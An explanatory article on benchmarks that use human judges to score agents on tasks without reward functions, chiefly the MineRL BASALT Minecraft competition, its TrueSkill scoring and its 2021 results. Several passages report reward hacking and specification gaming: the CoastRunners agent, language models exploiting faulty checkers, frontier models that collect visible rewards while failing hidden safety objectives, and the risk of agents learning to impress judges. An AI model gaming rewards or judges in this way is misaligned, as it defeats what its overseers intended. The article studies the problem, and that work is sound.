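# Human-judged benchmarks for agents on tasks without a reward function

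## Tasks without a reward function, and why people judge them

A benchmark for AI agents is a fixed set of tasks with a method for scoring how well an agent does them. An agent is a program that acts step by step in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated house, and chooses each action based on what it observes. In most benchmarks another program does the scoring, for example by adding up game points or measuring how far a simulated robot has walked. A smaller group of benchmarks relies on people to score tasks that nobody knows how to score in code, but that a person can describe in a sentence and judge by looking at the results. One such task is to build a waterfall in Minecraft, a video game about gathering materials and building with blocks, and then take a scenic picture of it. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) call these fuzzy tasks in *BEDD*, a public dataset for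 training and testing agents on them.

### Reward functions and specification gaming

The well-known AI successes in Go, Dota and StarCraft came from reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that bring the largest total reward. The program that computes the reward is the reward function. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) point out in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that all three games had a reward function that someone could write down precisely. The agent gets no other description of the task, so if the function rewards something that usually accompanies the goal, the agent learns to produce that thing whether or not it achieves the goal.

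The boat-racing game CoastRunners shows what can go wrong when a score stands in for the intended task. Most people would say the aim is to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. Researchers at OpenAI trained an agent on the game, assuming that a high score would mean a well-run race. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the outcome in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players without ever finishing the race.

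When an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend, researchers call it specification gaming or reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts the cases into two overlapping kinds. In one, the scoring rule is flawed, as in CoastRunners, where the game's rules allowed the boat to circle the lagoon. In the other, the rule is reasonable but the environment has a bug or a gap that lets the agent skip the challenge.

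The problem also affects language models, which are now often trained by reinforcement learning on rewards from automatic checkers of mathematical answers and computer code. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of what happens when such a checker makes mistakes. In one experiment it covers, the checker wrongly rewarded responses that contained the word "python", and the model's first-try accuracy on arithmetic problems ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent with a sound checker. Random mistakes mostly just slow learning, because a model cannot learn to trigger them. Models can also game a faulty reward without further training on it. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that frontier models, placed in simple text-based worlds with no practice, earned high visible rewards while failing hidden safety objectives.

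Shah and colleagues attribute the problem to treating the reward function during training as the single source of truth about correct behaviour in every possible situation. The function is only evidence of what the designers wanted, and possibly poor evidence.

One could presumably fix CoastRunners by rewarding the agent for progress round the course, but many tasks have no such fix. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Team, 2021) uses a simulated house, the Playhouse, in which a person can ask an agent to fetch things, answer questions or lay out a meal. The team judged a programmed reward infeasible because the range of possible requests is vast, and whether the agent has met one is often ambiguous or a matter of opinion. It did write automatic checks for six narrow tasks, purely for testing, but even these made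 errors. An agent asked to name an object's colour might reasonably answer "light blue", "cyan" or "sky blue", and the script could not cover every valid reply. For lifting, it was unclear how high was high enough, particularly if the object was a table. When the team later corrected its check for counting tasks, the score changed by up to 30 percent.

### Learning from human feedback

The alternative is to train on information from people about what they want. Shah and colleagues call this learning from human feedback, using "feedback" loosely to cover examples given in advance as well as corrections made afterwards.

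A demonstration is a recording of a person doing the task, including the actions they took at each moment. Behavioural cloning trains an agent to predict those actions from what the person saw, and the agent then acts on its predictions. This would probably have avoided the lagoon problem, since nearly all human players head for the finish. But a small error can lead the agent into a situation that appears in none of the recordings, so it has no example to copy.

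Some behaviour is hard to demonstrate at all. A person can recognise a good backflip by a one-legged robot without being able to steer the robot through one. For such cases Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used comparisons: they showed people two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. The answers trained a reward model, which is a network that predicts human judgements and whose output can then serve as the reward. If the network assigns clip A a total reward of R(A) and clip B a total of R(B), the basic formula for the chance that a person prefers A is

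e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

Two options with equal totals each have an even chance of being preferred, and a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring option about a 73 percent chance. Training adjusts the network until these chances fit the answers people gave. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the simulated robot could do one backflip after another and land upright each time.

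A reward model only approximates what people want, and an agent can exploit its errors too. When Christiano and colleagues gathered comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. Gathering new comparisons of the agent's current behavior during training helped prevent this.

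### Game benchmarks that give the goal away

Researchers usually tested methods that learn from human feedback on games that already had a reward function. They hid the reward from the agent, trained it on human feedback, and then used the hidden reward to score it. This takes little effort and gives an exact score, but it tests the feedback only if an agent without any feedback would do badly. In several standard games, such an agent does surprisingly well.

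Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on 48 Atari games without showing them the score. Each agent was rewarded only for surprise, measured by how badly it had predicted what would happen next. One version collected more game points than a randomly acting agent in 75 percent of the games, and another did so in 70 percent. Random play is easy to beat, but in some games the curious agents came close to agents trained on the score. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, each hit leaves a more complicated pattern that is harder to predict, so a curious agent scores points while seeking surprise. Losing brings back the full wall of bricks, which the agent has seen many times, so it also tries not to lose. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works in these games because designers are good at using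 novelty to lead the player onwards. In a few games, however, the curious agent did worse than random play.

The end of an episode (one complete attempt at the task) can also reveal the goal. In many games an episode ends when the player dies, and an agent whose only reward is one point for each moment it stays alive can reach a high score in Breakout. Burda and colleagues therefore did not tell their agents when an episode ended, so their results show how much information about the goal still reaches an agent without that signal.

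The clearest case is Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should hop forwards. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) studied a method in which one network learns to tell an expert's actions from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for passing as the expert. They left that network untrained and fixed its output at 0.5, which rates the expert and the agent as equally likely. The method's formula then gave the agent the same reward, ln 2 or about 0.69, at every step, whatever it did. Without demonstrations or any information about hopping, the agent still scored about 1,000 on Hopper's real reward function, roughly a third of an expert's score, and beat behavioural cloning.

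The game's rules explain most of this. According to Gymnasium's *Hopper* documentation, the robot earns one point for each step it stays upright, plus points for forward speed and minus a small penalty for effort. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps and ends early if the robot falls, so a robot that simply balanced on the spot until time ran out would score about 1,000. A constant positive reward teaches the robot to do this, because it can collect more reward only by keeping the episode going. The win over behavioural cloning should count for somewhat less, since the experimenters had kept only one in every twenty steps of the demonstrations to make imitation harder. Even so, a method for learning from people could get a respectable Hopper score without learning anything from them.

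Datasets of recorded play have the same defect. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) describes many standard datasets on which an agent did about as well, or better, after the experimenters replaced every reward with zero or a constant. In response, researchers have sensibly begun to check for this. For example, *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) first trains agents on zero, random and reversed rewards, and treats a dataset as unsuitable if they do well.

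Designers can also remove cues about the reward from the environment. Christiano and colleagues removed early endings from their robot tasks and hid the loss of a life from their Atari agents. *seals User Guide* (Gleave, Freire and colleagues, 2020) offers standard tasks rebuilt in a similar way, with no episode endings that give away the reward and no score visible on the screen. This keeps the exact automatic score, but the benchmark still covers only tasks that have a reward function, where human feedback is least needed.

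Shah and colleagues instead chose Minecraft, an open world with no single aim that people use for all sorts of projects. In Minecraft, unlike in Hopper, an agent that merely stays alive or seeks novelty learns nothing about the intended task, such as whether somebody wanted a waterfall or a house. A wandering agent will still occasionally walk into a cave, and finding one was among the four tasks in their competition.

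### What judges measure, and how

Tasks without a reward function have no automatic score. Shah and colleagues argue that any measure other than human judgement would probably need the formal specification that fuzzy tasks lack, and they call human evaluation "an unavoidable evil". Judges may disagree about the same behaviour, so nobody can reproduce the scores exactly. They may also overlook things that matter or focus on things that do not. Researchers cannot tell from a low score alone why an agent did badly. Single judgements are also noisy, so a stable result requires many of them, which the organisers estimate costs about $100 per entry.

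The judgements should capture intent fulfilment, which means that the agent does what the person asking wanted, including what that person left unsaid. Shah and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to buy her a diamond necklace without realising that she would then be unable to pay the rent. A human assistant would probably mention the rent and ask before going ahead. A program that checked only for a completed purchase would give full marks to an assistant that bought the necklace without mentioning the rent. A human judge can do better, but only if the judge knows about the rent and thinks of it. A human score is therefore also a stand-in for intent, though usually a closer one than the program's score. How close it is depends a good deal on four choices that the designers of every human-judged benchmark have to make.

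Judges can interact with the agent live or watch a recording. The Interactive Agents Team had people give the agent instructions inside the Playhouse and respond to it as it acted. The Minecraft competition showed its judges videos. Live judges can follow up and change what they ask for, while a recording lets several judges assess the same behaviour.

The judge can say which of two attempts was better, or whether a single attempt succeeded. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores. A comparison can also show differences in quality between two attempts that both succeeded or both failed. But a ranking built from comparisons does not show whether even the top agent can do the task. A success rate does, and readers can compare it with the rate for human players, provided that the judges use roughly the same standard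 for success.

Benchmark designers also have to decide how much to ask judges. A single overall question lets the judge weigh everything, including unstated expectations, but doesn't show the agent's developers the reasons for the judgment. More specific questions give developers some of that information, though a judge may still be reacting to a feature that no question covers. Different questions can also measure different things. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a separate prize for which judges compared agents on how human-like they seemed, whether or not they had done the task well.

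Finally, benchmark designers have to choose the judges. Experts know the environment and can spot a clumsy solution, but they are scarce. A crowd is larger and cheaper per judgement, but its members may never have played the game. Christiano and colleagues used both. Contractors given a one- or two-sentence description of the task supplied most of the feedback on the standard games, and the researchers themselves judged the backflips. In the Playhouse, the person who made the request was the judge. That person may not be an expert but knows what the request meant, whereas someone who watches a video later has to work it out from the words.

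## How the BASALT competition scored a waterfall

Shah and colleagues first ran MineRL BASALT, a Minecraft competition, in 2021 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. MineRL is a software package that lets an agent play Minecraft, and BASALT stands for Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks. Judges watched recordings of the agents instead of interacting with them live, and compared them instead of marking each one separately. The organisers hired contractors as judges for the final ranking. They ran the competition again in 2022 with the same four tasks but changed some details.

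### The four tasks

Competitors and judges read the same description of each task on AIcrowd, the website that hosted the competition. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto et al., 2023) reprints the 2022 wording, including the time limits below.

| Task | Where the agent starts | What it carries | Time limit (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | Grassy plains | Nothing (a snowball in 2021) | 3 minutes |
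| MakeWaterfall | Steep hills | Water, a stone pickaxe and shovel, 20 blocks of cobblestone | 5 minutes |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | In or near a village | 64 fence posts, 64 gates, and carrots, seeds and wheat for luring animals | 5 minutes |
| BuildVillageHouse | In or near a village | A stone pickaxe and axe, and materials for several styles of house | 12 minutes |

In FindCave, the agent has to end the episode once it is inside a cave, and it may not dig down from the surface to reach one. The village tasks have more conditions. The pen must stand next to a house, have a gate, and hold at least two animals of a single kind. The agent may kill animals of another kind that wander in, but it may not take animals from an existing pen. The house must match the style of the village and stand in an appropriate place, such as beside the path. When the house is finished, the agent has to turn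 round slowly to show the walls and roof. The house need not be an exact copy of a neighbouring one, and the organisers preferred slight deviations within the same style.

Both village tasks also forbid harming the village. AIcrowd's *CreateVillageAnimalPen* page gives taking animals from existing pens, damaging houses or farms, and attacking villagers as examples of harm. A judge would probably also count walling a villager into a corner, though it isn't on the list. The same page allows the agent to reshape the ground near a house to make room for the pen, so whether digging counts as damage can depend on a difference of a few blocks.

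### The waterfall and its picture

MakeWaterfall asks for a beautiful waterfall and then a scenic picture of it. The 2021 proposal and AIcrowd's *MakeWaterfall* page both gave the agent two buckets of water. One bucket is enough for a large waterfall in Minecraft, and two give the agent an endless supply. (MineRL's *General Information*, which documents the software, lists only one bucket for the same task, and so does MineRL's page on the 2022 version.)

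Minecraft has no camera, so in 2021 the agent took a picture of the waterfall by throwing a snowball. The throw ended the episode, and whatever the agent had in view at that moment counted as the picture. For 2022 the organisers moved to a new simulator in which agents see and control the game much as people do. For example, agents now had to open the inventory screen to craft items (AIcrowd, *Welcome to NeurIPS 2022*, 2022). They took the picture and ended the episode by pressing the ESCAPE key instead of throwing a snowball.

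Judges had to consider whether the agent had made a waterfall at all and how attractive its picture was. The proposal sets no weights for these two criteria. If one agent makes a small, dull waterfall and frames it well, while another makes an impressive one but leaves it out of the picture, the judge has to decide which did better.

The organisers' starter agent shows why judges needed to see the whole episode. They trained it by behavioural cloning on the human demonstrations, and it learned to walk up to waterfalls but usually did not create one. Pouring water is a tiny fraction of the actions in a demonstration, and most of the rest is walking in the hills. The agent also had no memory, so, as AIcrowd notes, it could hardly tell its own waterfall from one that was already there. Such an agent can finish with a picture of a natural waterfall. A program that checked only the final image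 might pass it, but a judge watching the video can see that the agent never poured any water.

### From a trained agent to a comparison

Teams could build their agents almost any way they liked, which the proposal calls a "no-holds-barred" approach. They could write rules by hand, learn from the 40 to 80 demonstrations supplied for each task, or collect their own feedback. The main restriction was that they could not extract hidden information from the Minecraft simulator, such as the distance to the nearest tree, because the real world offers no equivalent. Training on all four tasks was also limited to four days of computing and ten hours of live human feedback.

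Human judging made these loose rules workable. In MineRL Diamond, a sister competition with a reward function, the organisers restricted methods to stop teams from building in their own knowledge of the game. In BASALT, any way of making a good waterfall counted as progress. Shah and colleagues later reported that competitors in 2021 had barely any questions about the rules, unlike in other competitions.

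Each team submitted one trained agent per task. Minecraft generates a world from a number called a seed, and the organisers ran each agent in worlds from seeds it had not trained on, so it could not succeed by memorising where the caves were. The organisers recorded a video of each attempt.

In a match, a judge watched two agents attempt the same task in the same world and said which had done better, or called it a draw. Using the same world kept one agent from looking better just because it had started near a cave. Under the proposal, judges would also read the task description and study example attempts beforehand, so that they started with similar standards.

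The judges saw a sharper picture than the agents did. Agents usually trained on very low-resolution images to save computing power. For the evaluation, the organisers ran the game at normal resolution, recorded it for the judges, and shrank each frame before passing it to the agent. Shrunken frames differ slightly from images rendered at low resolution. A person would not notice the difference, but a neural network can be sensitive to it, so an agent might do worse in the evaluation than in training for a reason the judges could not see. AIcrowd guessed that this would matter little. Cautious teams could train on shrunken frames instead, which took two to three times as long.

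Judging happened in two rounds. In the first, competitors and visitors to the website compared videos, with a $500 lottery as an incentive. The organisers planned to send the best 50 agents to a second round, which only paid contractors would judge, to prevent sabotage by competitors. They did not pay judges from the start because, at about $100 per submission, judging a hundred submissions would have cost $10,000, nearly as much as the $11,000 in prizes.

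After the scoring, the organisers inspected the leading teams' code and retrained their agents from scratch. They would have disqualified any team whose retrained agent behaved very differently from its submitted one, but none of the agents did.

### How TrueSkill turns comparisons into a score

The judges' answers were wins, losses and draws, which the organisers turned into scores using TrueSkill. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel designed this rating system at Microsoft to match players in online games, and described it in *TrueSkill*. It represents what is known about an agent's skill on each task as a bell curve, whose mean μ is the estimate of skill and whose standard deviation σ is the uncertainty.

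An agent does not perform equally well every time. It may pour a fine waterfall on one hillside and get stuck on the next. TrueSkill therefore assumes that performance in each match varies around the agent's skill, with standard deviation β. In BASALT this noise also has to cover the judges, since two people can watch the same pair of videos and disagree. The agent with the higher performance wins if its lead is larger than a draw margin, ε. Otherwise the match is a draw. The chance that A beats B is then

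P(A beats B) = Φ((μA − μB − ε) / √(2β² + σA² + σB²))

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, so Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is about 0.84. The numerator is A's expected lead minus the draw margin. The denominator combines the noise in the two performances with the uncertainty about the two skills. The formula uses only the difference between the agents' skills, so adding ten points to every agent's score would not change the result. A score therefore has meaning only within the group of agents that the judges compared.

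In the standard settings that Herbrich and colleagues describe, a new player starts with μ = 25 and σ = 25/3, or about 8.33, and β is half of that, about 4.17. The draw margin follows from how often equally skilled players are expected to draw:

draw rate = 2Φ(ε / (β√2)) − 1

A typical software version, published on Docs.rs, assumes a draw rate of 10 percent by default, which gives ε = 0.74.

Suppose A and B are both new and A wins their first match. Write c for the denominator above, which is 13.18 here, and t for the whole fraction, which is (0 − 0.74)/13.18 = −0.056. The update for a win is

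μA rises by (σA²/c) × v, and μB falls by (σB²/c) × v, where v = φ(t)/Φ(t)

and φ(t) is the height of the standard bell curve at t. With these numbers σ²/c is 5.27 and v is 0.834, so A gains 4.4 points and B loses 4.4. Both uncertainties shrink, because the match has provided some information about each agent. In the second match the judge calls a draw.

| | μ of A | μ of B | σ of each | Chance that A wins the next match |
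|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any match | 25.0 | 25.0 | 8.3 | 48% |
| After A wins | 29.4 | 20.6 | 7.2 | 75% |
| After a draw | 26.1 | 23.9 | 5.7 | 56% |

The draw in the second match lowered A's mean by 3.3 points and raised B's by the same amount, because A was the favourite. A draw between equally rated agents would not have changed their means. More surprising results cause larger changes. If A had won the second match too, each mean would have moved by only 1.8 points. A win for B would have moved each by 6.0 points and put B ahead.

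With so few matches, the scores also depend on the order of the results. If the draw comes before the win, A ends 6.5 points ahead instead of the 2.2 in the table. TrueSkill stores a separate bell curve for each agent, so after an opening draw it keeps no record that the two skills are probably close. The effect should shrink as matches accumulate, and the 2021 judges made thousands of comparisons. By the end, the typical uncertainty for one agent had fallen to about 0.7.

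That figure probably overstates how well anyone knew what the agents could do. In 2022, for example, the organisers tested each agent in ten worlds per task. Collecting more judgements of the videos from those worlds reduces σ, but it adds no information about how the agent would behave in other worlds.

The ratings also depend on how many draws TrueSkill is set to expect. Milani and colleagues put the share of draws in 2021 at 80 percent. At that setting, the same win and draw leave A 4.5 points ahead instead of 2.2. TrueSkill also makes the chance of a draw depend on the gap between the two agents, not on how good they both are. That fails in correspondence chess, where the strongest players draw most of their games, and *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025) proposes a rating system that lets the draw rate vary with strength. In BASALT, weak agents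 may well draw more often than strong ones, because a judge has no basis for choosing between two agents that wander the hills without pouring any water, while two real waterfalls usually differ.

### Choosing the next pair, and the alternatives to TrueSkill

Because each judgement costs money, the proposal has the organisers pick each new match for the information it is likely to add. Herbrich and colleagues point out that a match is most informative when its result is hardest to predict. If one agent builds waterfalls and another spins on the spot, the result is obvious in advance, but a match between two agents with similar skill estimates can change the ranking.

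This was one reason to prefer TrueSkill to Elo, the older system that chess uses. Elo gives each player a single number, and after a game the winner takes points from the loser, with more points for a surprising win. It doesn't measure uncertainty, so it can't distinguish an agent that has played 200 matches from one that has played two. TrueSkill changes an agent's score quickly at first, then more slowly as the agent plays more matches.

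Herbrich and colleagues compared TrueSkill and Elo on results from the video game Halo 2. In one-against-one games, TrueSkill predicted the wrong winner 32.4 percent of the time and Elo 33.2 percent. The researchers then took the 20 percent of games that each system rated most even and tested the other system on them. Elo was wrong on 41 percent of TrueSkill's picks, and TrueSkill on 31 percent of Elo's. Even games are harder to predict, so TrueSkill was better at finding them, which is what saves judges' time.

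The BASALT organisers also liked that TrueSkill can rank more than two competitors in one match, so a judge could in principle compare several videos at once. In both years, however, they showed judges only two at a time. TrueSkill can also track players who improve with practice, but this was irrelevant because a submitted agent does not change.

The organisers decided against having judges score each agent alone because the tasks were so hard that most attempts would be partial failures, and it was unclear how to score those. If an agent poured its water but walked away without taking a picture, one judge might give it three out of ten and another six, but both would probably agree that it did better than an agent that never found a slope.

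### One score from four tasks

Each agent had a TrueSkill score for its own task, and the organisers had to combine a team's four scores into one. Simply averaging them would give most weight to whichever task had the widest spread. The usual remedy is to subtract the average score on the task and divide by the standard deviation. Shah and colleagues added one change:

normalised score = (x − μ) / max(σ, 1)

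Here x is an agent's TrueSkill estimate, and μ and σ are now the mean and standard deviation of those estimates across all agents on one task. The divisor is σ or 1, whichever is larger. A team's final score is the average of its four normalised scores.

The 2021 results for BuildVillageHouse show why the floor of 1 is necessary. No team made much progress on this task. The estimates had a standard deviation of only about 0.09, and the gap between the best and worst agents was 0.30, less than half the uncertainty of 0.7 on a single agent, so the ranking was essentially noise. The top agent was 0.18 points above the average. Without the floor, dividing by 0.09 would have turned this into a score of about 2.1, while the best waterfall agent would have received about 3.0. A meaningless lead in house building would have counted about 70 percent as much as a clear lead in waterfalls, and the team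 that won the competition would have come fourth.

In three of the four tasks the standard deviation was below the floor of 1, so the divisor was 1 and the formula only subtracted the average. The final result was therefore close to the plain average that normalisation was meant to improve on, and MakeWaterfall, which had the widest spread, had the most influence. This seems reasonable when a narrow spread means that all the agents failed in the same way, but less so if judges could reliably tell the agents apart and the differences were small. The effect of the floor also depends on TrueSkill's scale. If new players started at 250 instead of 25, with everything else scaled to match, a floor of 1 would hardly ever apply.

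### Does it matter if the judges are biased?

The proposal at least partly addresses three of the four problems it lists with human judges. The videos stay the same, so a second evaluation should give similar, if not identical, scores. To help explain low scores, the organisers planned to ask judges extra questions about particular features of each attempt. The example attempts and a large number of matches should reduce the noise.

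More matches do not fix the remaining problem, which is bias in what judges notice and reward. If most judges are impressed by an agent that walks smoothly, regardless of what it does with its bucket, nearly every comparison pushes the scores in the same direction. TrueSkill's uncertainty estimate then keeps shrinking around a score that includes the judges' mistake.

Shah and colleagues did not consider this a major problem for the competition. They argued that competitors should aim for what the judges will reward rather than what the organisers care about. In real use it would be important to check that judgements correlate with real value, but this check isn't necessary for a competition.

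This argument is mostly right about fairness, since all the teams faced the same judges, and a shared taste for tall waterfalls is no more unfair than a rule that awards points for height. But teams can aim for the judges' taste only if they can find out what it is. The organisers relied on the public leaderboard for that, and it did not work. Shah and colleagues reported in their retrospective that the leaderboard had too few comparisons for a reliable ranking, and that the final order was completely different. On one page of the public results for BuildVillageHouse on AIcrowd, the estimates run from 17.6 to 32.5, each with an uncertainty of about 2.7. Some of those entries were earlier versions of agents, but the range is still very wide compared with the 0.30 points that separated the finalists. The public judges were also different people from the contractors, so even a precise public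 ranking might have misled teams about the contractors' taste.

The reply is weaker as a defence of the competition's purpose, which was to encourage methods for building agents that do what people intend. The proposal criticises designers for treating a reward function as the single source of truth, but telling competitors to aim for whatever the judges reward gives the judges the same role. A method could then win by impressing people who watch videos, and researchers would take the win as evidence that it follows intent well. This was probably a small risk in 2021, because the agents were too weak to exploit the judges' preferences and judges were often comparing two failures. The risk grows as agents improve, particularly in a task like MakeWaterfall, where part of the score explicitly depends on how the result looks.

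The organisers did not entirely follow their own advice either. They cared about how a team had built its agent, which judges could not see in a video, and in 2021 they gave a separate prize for creative research. Milani and colleagues write that there is usually some way to place high in such competitions without meaningfully following their intent. In 2022, the aim was to adapt large pretrained models with human feedback. One team followed this aim closely but scored poorly with the judges, and one of the competition's advisers gave the team a research prize anyway.

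## BASALT 2021: results from hired judges

About 300 people registered for the first BASALT competition, and ten teams entered agents for all four tasks. Contractors then made thousands of comparisons to rank the agents. In their retrospective, Shah and colleagues thank only eight people for the comparisons that decided the winners. The organisers had allowed two weeks for the judging, but it took longer, and they finished only about a week before the December workshop. They advised future organisers to allow three months.

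### The leaderboard

The table shows TrueSkill scores, normalised for each task so that zero is the average of the 11 agents listed. The baseline is the organisers' starter agent.

| Team | Average | Waterfall | Animal pen | FindCave | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | 0.67 | 2.81 | 0.15 | −0.23 | −0.06 |
| obsidian | 0.61 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 0.15 |
| NotYourRL | 0.55 | 0.13 | 1.59 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
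| mina | 0.05 | −0.71 | −0.08 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| yamato.kataoka | −0.10 | 0.00 | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.00 |
| Reforcos_de_Minecraft | −0.17 | 0.18 | −0.25 | −0.60 | −0.03 |
| UEF | −0.19 | −0.49 | −0.03 | −0.19 | −0.05 |
| Baseline | −0.21 | −0.43 | −0.04 | −0.26 | −0.12 |
| chrischongtt | −0.30 | −0.32 | −0.20 | −0.60 | −0.06 |
| Granite | −0.41 | −0.61 | −1.12 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| PA-P | −0.49 | −0.76 | −0.79 | −0.36 | −0.05 |

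KAIROS won because of its waterfalls:

(2.81 + 0.15 − 0.23 − 0.06) / 4 = 2.67 / 4 = 0.67

Its other three scores add up to −0.14, so it did slightly worse than an average entry on those tasks. The four scores of obsidian add up to 2.43, an average of 0.61, and those of NotYourRL add up to 2.19, an average of 0.55.

Because teams were ranked by their average score, one big lead could make up for ordinary results elsewhere. Although obsidian came first or second on every task and beat KAIROS on three of the four, it still lost to KAIROS overall. If the organisers had averaged placings instead, obsidian would have won easily and KAIROS would have come fourth, behind mina. But placings would have given the order on BuildVillageHouse, which was essentially noise, as much weight as KAIROS's huge lead on waterfalls.

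Normalisation does limit how much one task can count. An agent's score is its lead over the mean divided by the standard deviation, and an outstanding agent raises both the lead and the standard deviation. With 11 agents, no score can go much above 3, and an agent gets that far only if the other ten tie. KAIROS was already close to this limit, so a far more beautiful waterfall would have added very little to its score.

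The organisers counted all four tasks, hoping to encourage general methods over task-specific code. But first prize went to the team that relied most on task-specific code, ahead of one that used the same learning method for every task.

The table also doesn't show whether any of these agents were good at the tasks, because the ranking included no human players. On FindCave, which the organisers intended as the easiest task, the best agents clearly beat the baseline but succeeded far less often than people do.

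### How the top three agents worked

KAIROS built a state machine, a program that moves through a fixed series of steps as certain conditions are met. *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes the steps for the waterfall. A network trained on the human demonstrations steers the agent through the hills. When an image classifier detects that the agent is at the top of a mountain, hand-written code stacks blocks for extra height, looks down and pours the water. The agent then walks forward, turns round and throws the snowball to take its picture. Because KAIROS scripted the pouring, its agent did not need to learn that step, which the baseline had mostly failed to learn.

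To train the classifier, the team labelled 81,888 frames from the demonstrations with 13 labels, such as being inside a cave or facing a wall. More than half of the labels were "none". The rules barred agents from reading their position from the game, so the code estimated it from the agent's actions, adding 0.216 metres for each frame of walking. The estimated position kept changing even when the agent was stuck behind an obstacle.

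For the pen and the house, the agent looked for open ground and then replayed the actions of a person building one. This presumably produced much the same house in every village, although the task asked for one in the local style.

obsidian used inverse Q-learning. A Q-value, Q(s, a), estimates the total reward an agent will collect if it takes action a in situation s and acts well afterwards. Ordinary Q-learning works out these values from a reward function. Inverse Q-learning starts from demonstrations and searches for Q-values that make the demonstrators' actions look like good choices. These values imply a reward for each action:

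r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γV(s′)

Here V(s′) is the expected value of the next situation, and γ, a number slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. Unlike behavioural cloning, the method considers where an action leads. The version obsidian used also let the agent practise in Minecraft during training, so it could learn from situations its own mistakes had caused.

The team also gave the agent a memory. This helped it swim, which requires repeating one action for many steps. The memory made a large difference on MakeWaterfall, where the agent learned to stay near its new waterfall and end the episode there instead of wandering off.

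The NotYourRL team planned to combine deep Q-learning from demonstrations with a reward model trained on human comparisons of short clips, the approach Christiano and colleagues had used. Deep Q-learning from demonstrations learns Q-values from both human recordings and the agent's own play, and can give priority to the recordings, but it needs a reward, which the reward model would provide. The team ran out of time to collect human judgements, so a program labelled the clips by fixed rules. It always ranked a clip of a human player above one of the agent, and a clip of the agent above one of random play. Within an episode, it ranked later clips above earlier ones because the team assumed that most of the reward comes near the end.

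The reward model predicted these labels with over 80 percent accuracy on all four tasks, where guessing would give 50 percent. Yet training on its rewards did not visibly improve the agent's behaviour. Shah and colleagues report that this was probably because the good and bad examples were easy to tell apart but contained too little information about the task. The team's rules ranked a clip of a person walking uphill with a full bucket above a clip of the agent pouring out the water. A network can get most such pairs right by recognising how people move the camera, without learning anything about waterfalls. The 80 percent measured agreement with the labelling program, and nobody had checked how well the program agreed with people.

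NotYourRL left out the reward model and entered an agent trained only by imitation. The organisers still gave the team the prize for creative research. The competition was meant to promote learning from human feedback, and its rules allowed ten hours of live feedback in training, but none of the top teams used any. Their agents learned from demonstrations and, in KAIROS's case, labelled images.

### Draws and the order of the top three

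Milani and colleagues report that about 80 percent of the judgements in 2021 were draws, compared with 27 to 44 percent in 2022, when the judges were different. A draw is some evidence that the two agents perform similarly.

With so many draws, even an agent with a clear lead in the ratings wins few matches. On TrueSkill's standard scale, with the draw margin set for 80 percent draws, an agent rated one point above another would win 13 percent of their matches, lose 7 percent and draw the rest. The best score on FindCave, obsidian's 1.07, was about one point above that of an average entry.

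Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a second evaluation could plausibly have ordered the top three differently. A rough calculation suggests that this was quite likely. TrueSkill's uncertainty for one agent was about 0.7. If the errors on the four tasks were independent, the uncertainty in a team's average was about 0.7/√4 = 0.35, and in the difference between two teams about 0.35 × √2 = 0.5. KAIROS led obsidian by 0.06, which gives only a roughly 55 percent chance that it deserved the higher score. AIcrowd's *Problem Statements* lists a first prize of $5,000 and a second prize of $3,000, so $2,000 depended on this order. For NotYourRL and mina, whose scores were 0.50 apart, the chance that the higher-scoring team deserved its lead is about 85 percent.

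These scores also don't measure progress from one year to the next, because each score is relative to the other agents in that year's group. The 2022 winner's average of 0.73 is therefore not evidence that it was better than KAIROS's 2021 agent. The organisers could have linked the two scales by entering some of the same agents in both years under the same conditions. Milani and colleagues later made such links easier by publishing the 2022 videos and judgements, which lets judges compare new agents with old ones.

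### The public leaderboard

Without a reward function, teams found it hard to tell whether a change had improved their agent, and the public leaderboard was supposed to help. Shah and colleagues had planned to make each team compare other teams' agents whenever it submitted a new one. They expected this to take an hour or two for a full set of four agents. But volunteers supplied too few comparisons for the leaderboard to work.

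AIcrowd's public page for FindCave lists chrischongtt third, but the contractors ranked the same team joint last. The page records only one successful entry from chrischongtt, so both groups probably judged the same agent. The top entry on the public page for BuildVillageHouse came from an account that appears to belong to Cody Wild, one of the organisers. That entry was probably the baseline, which came last on that task in the final ranking.

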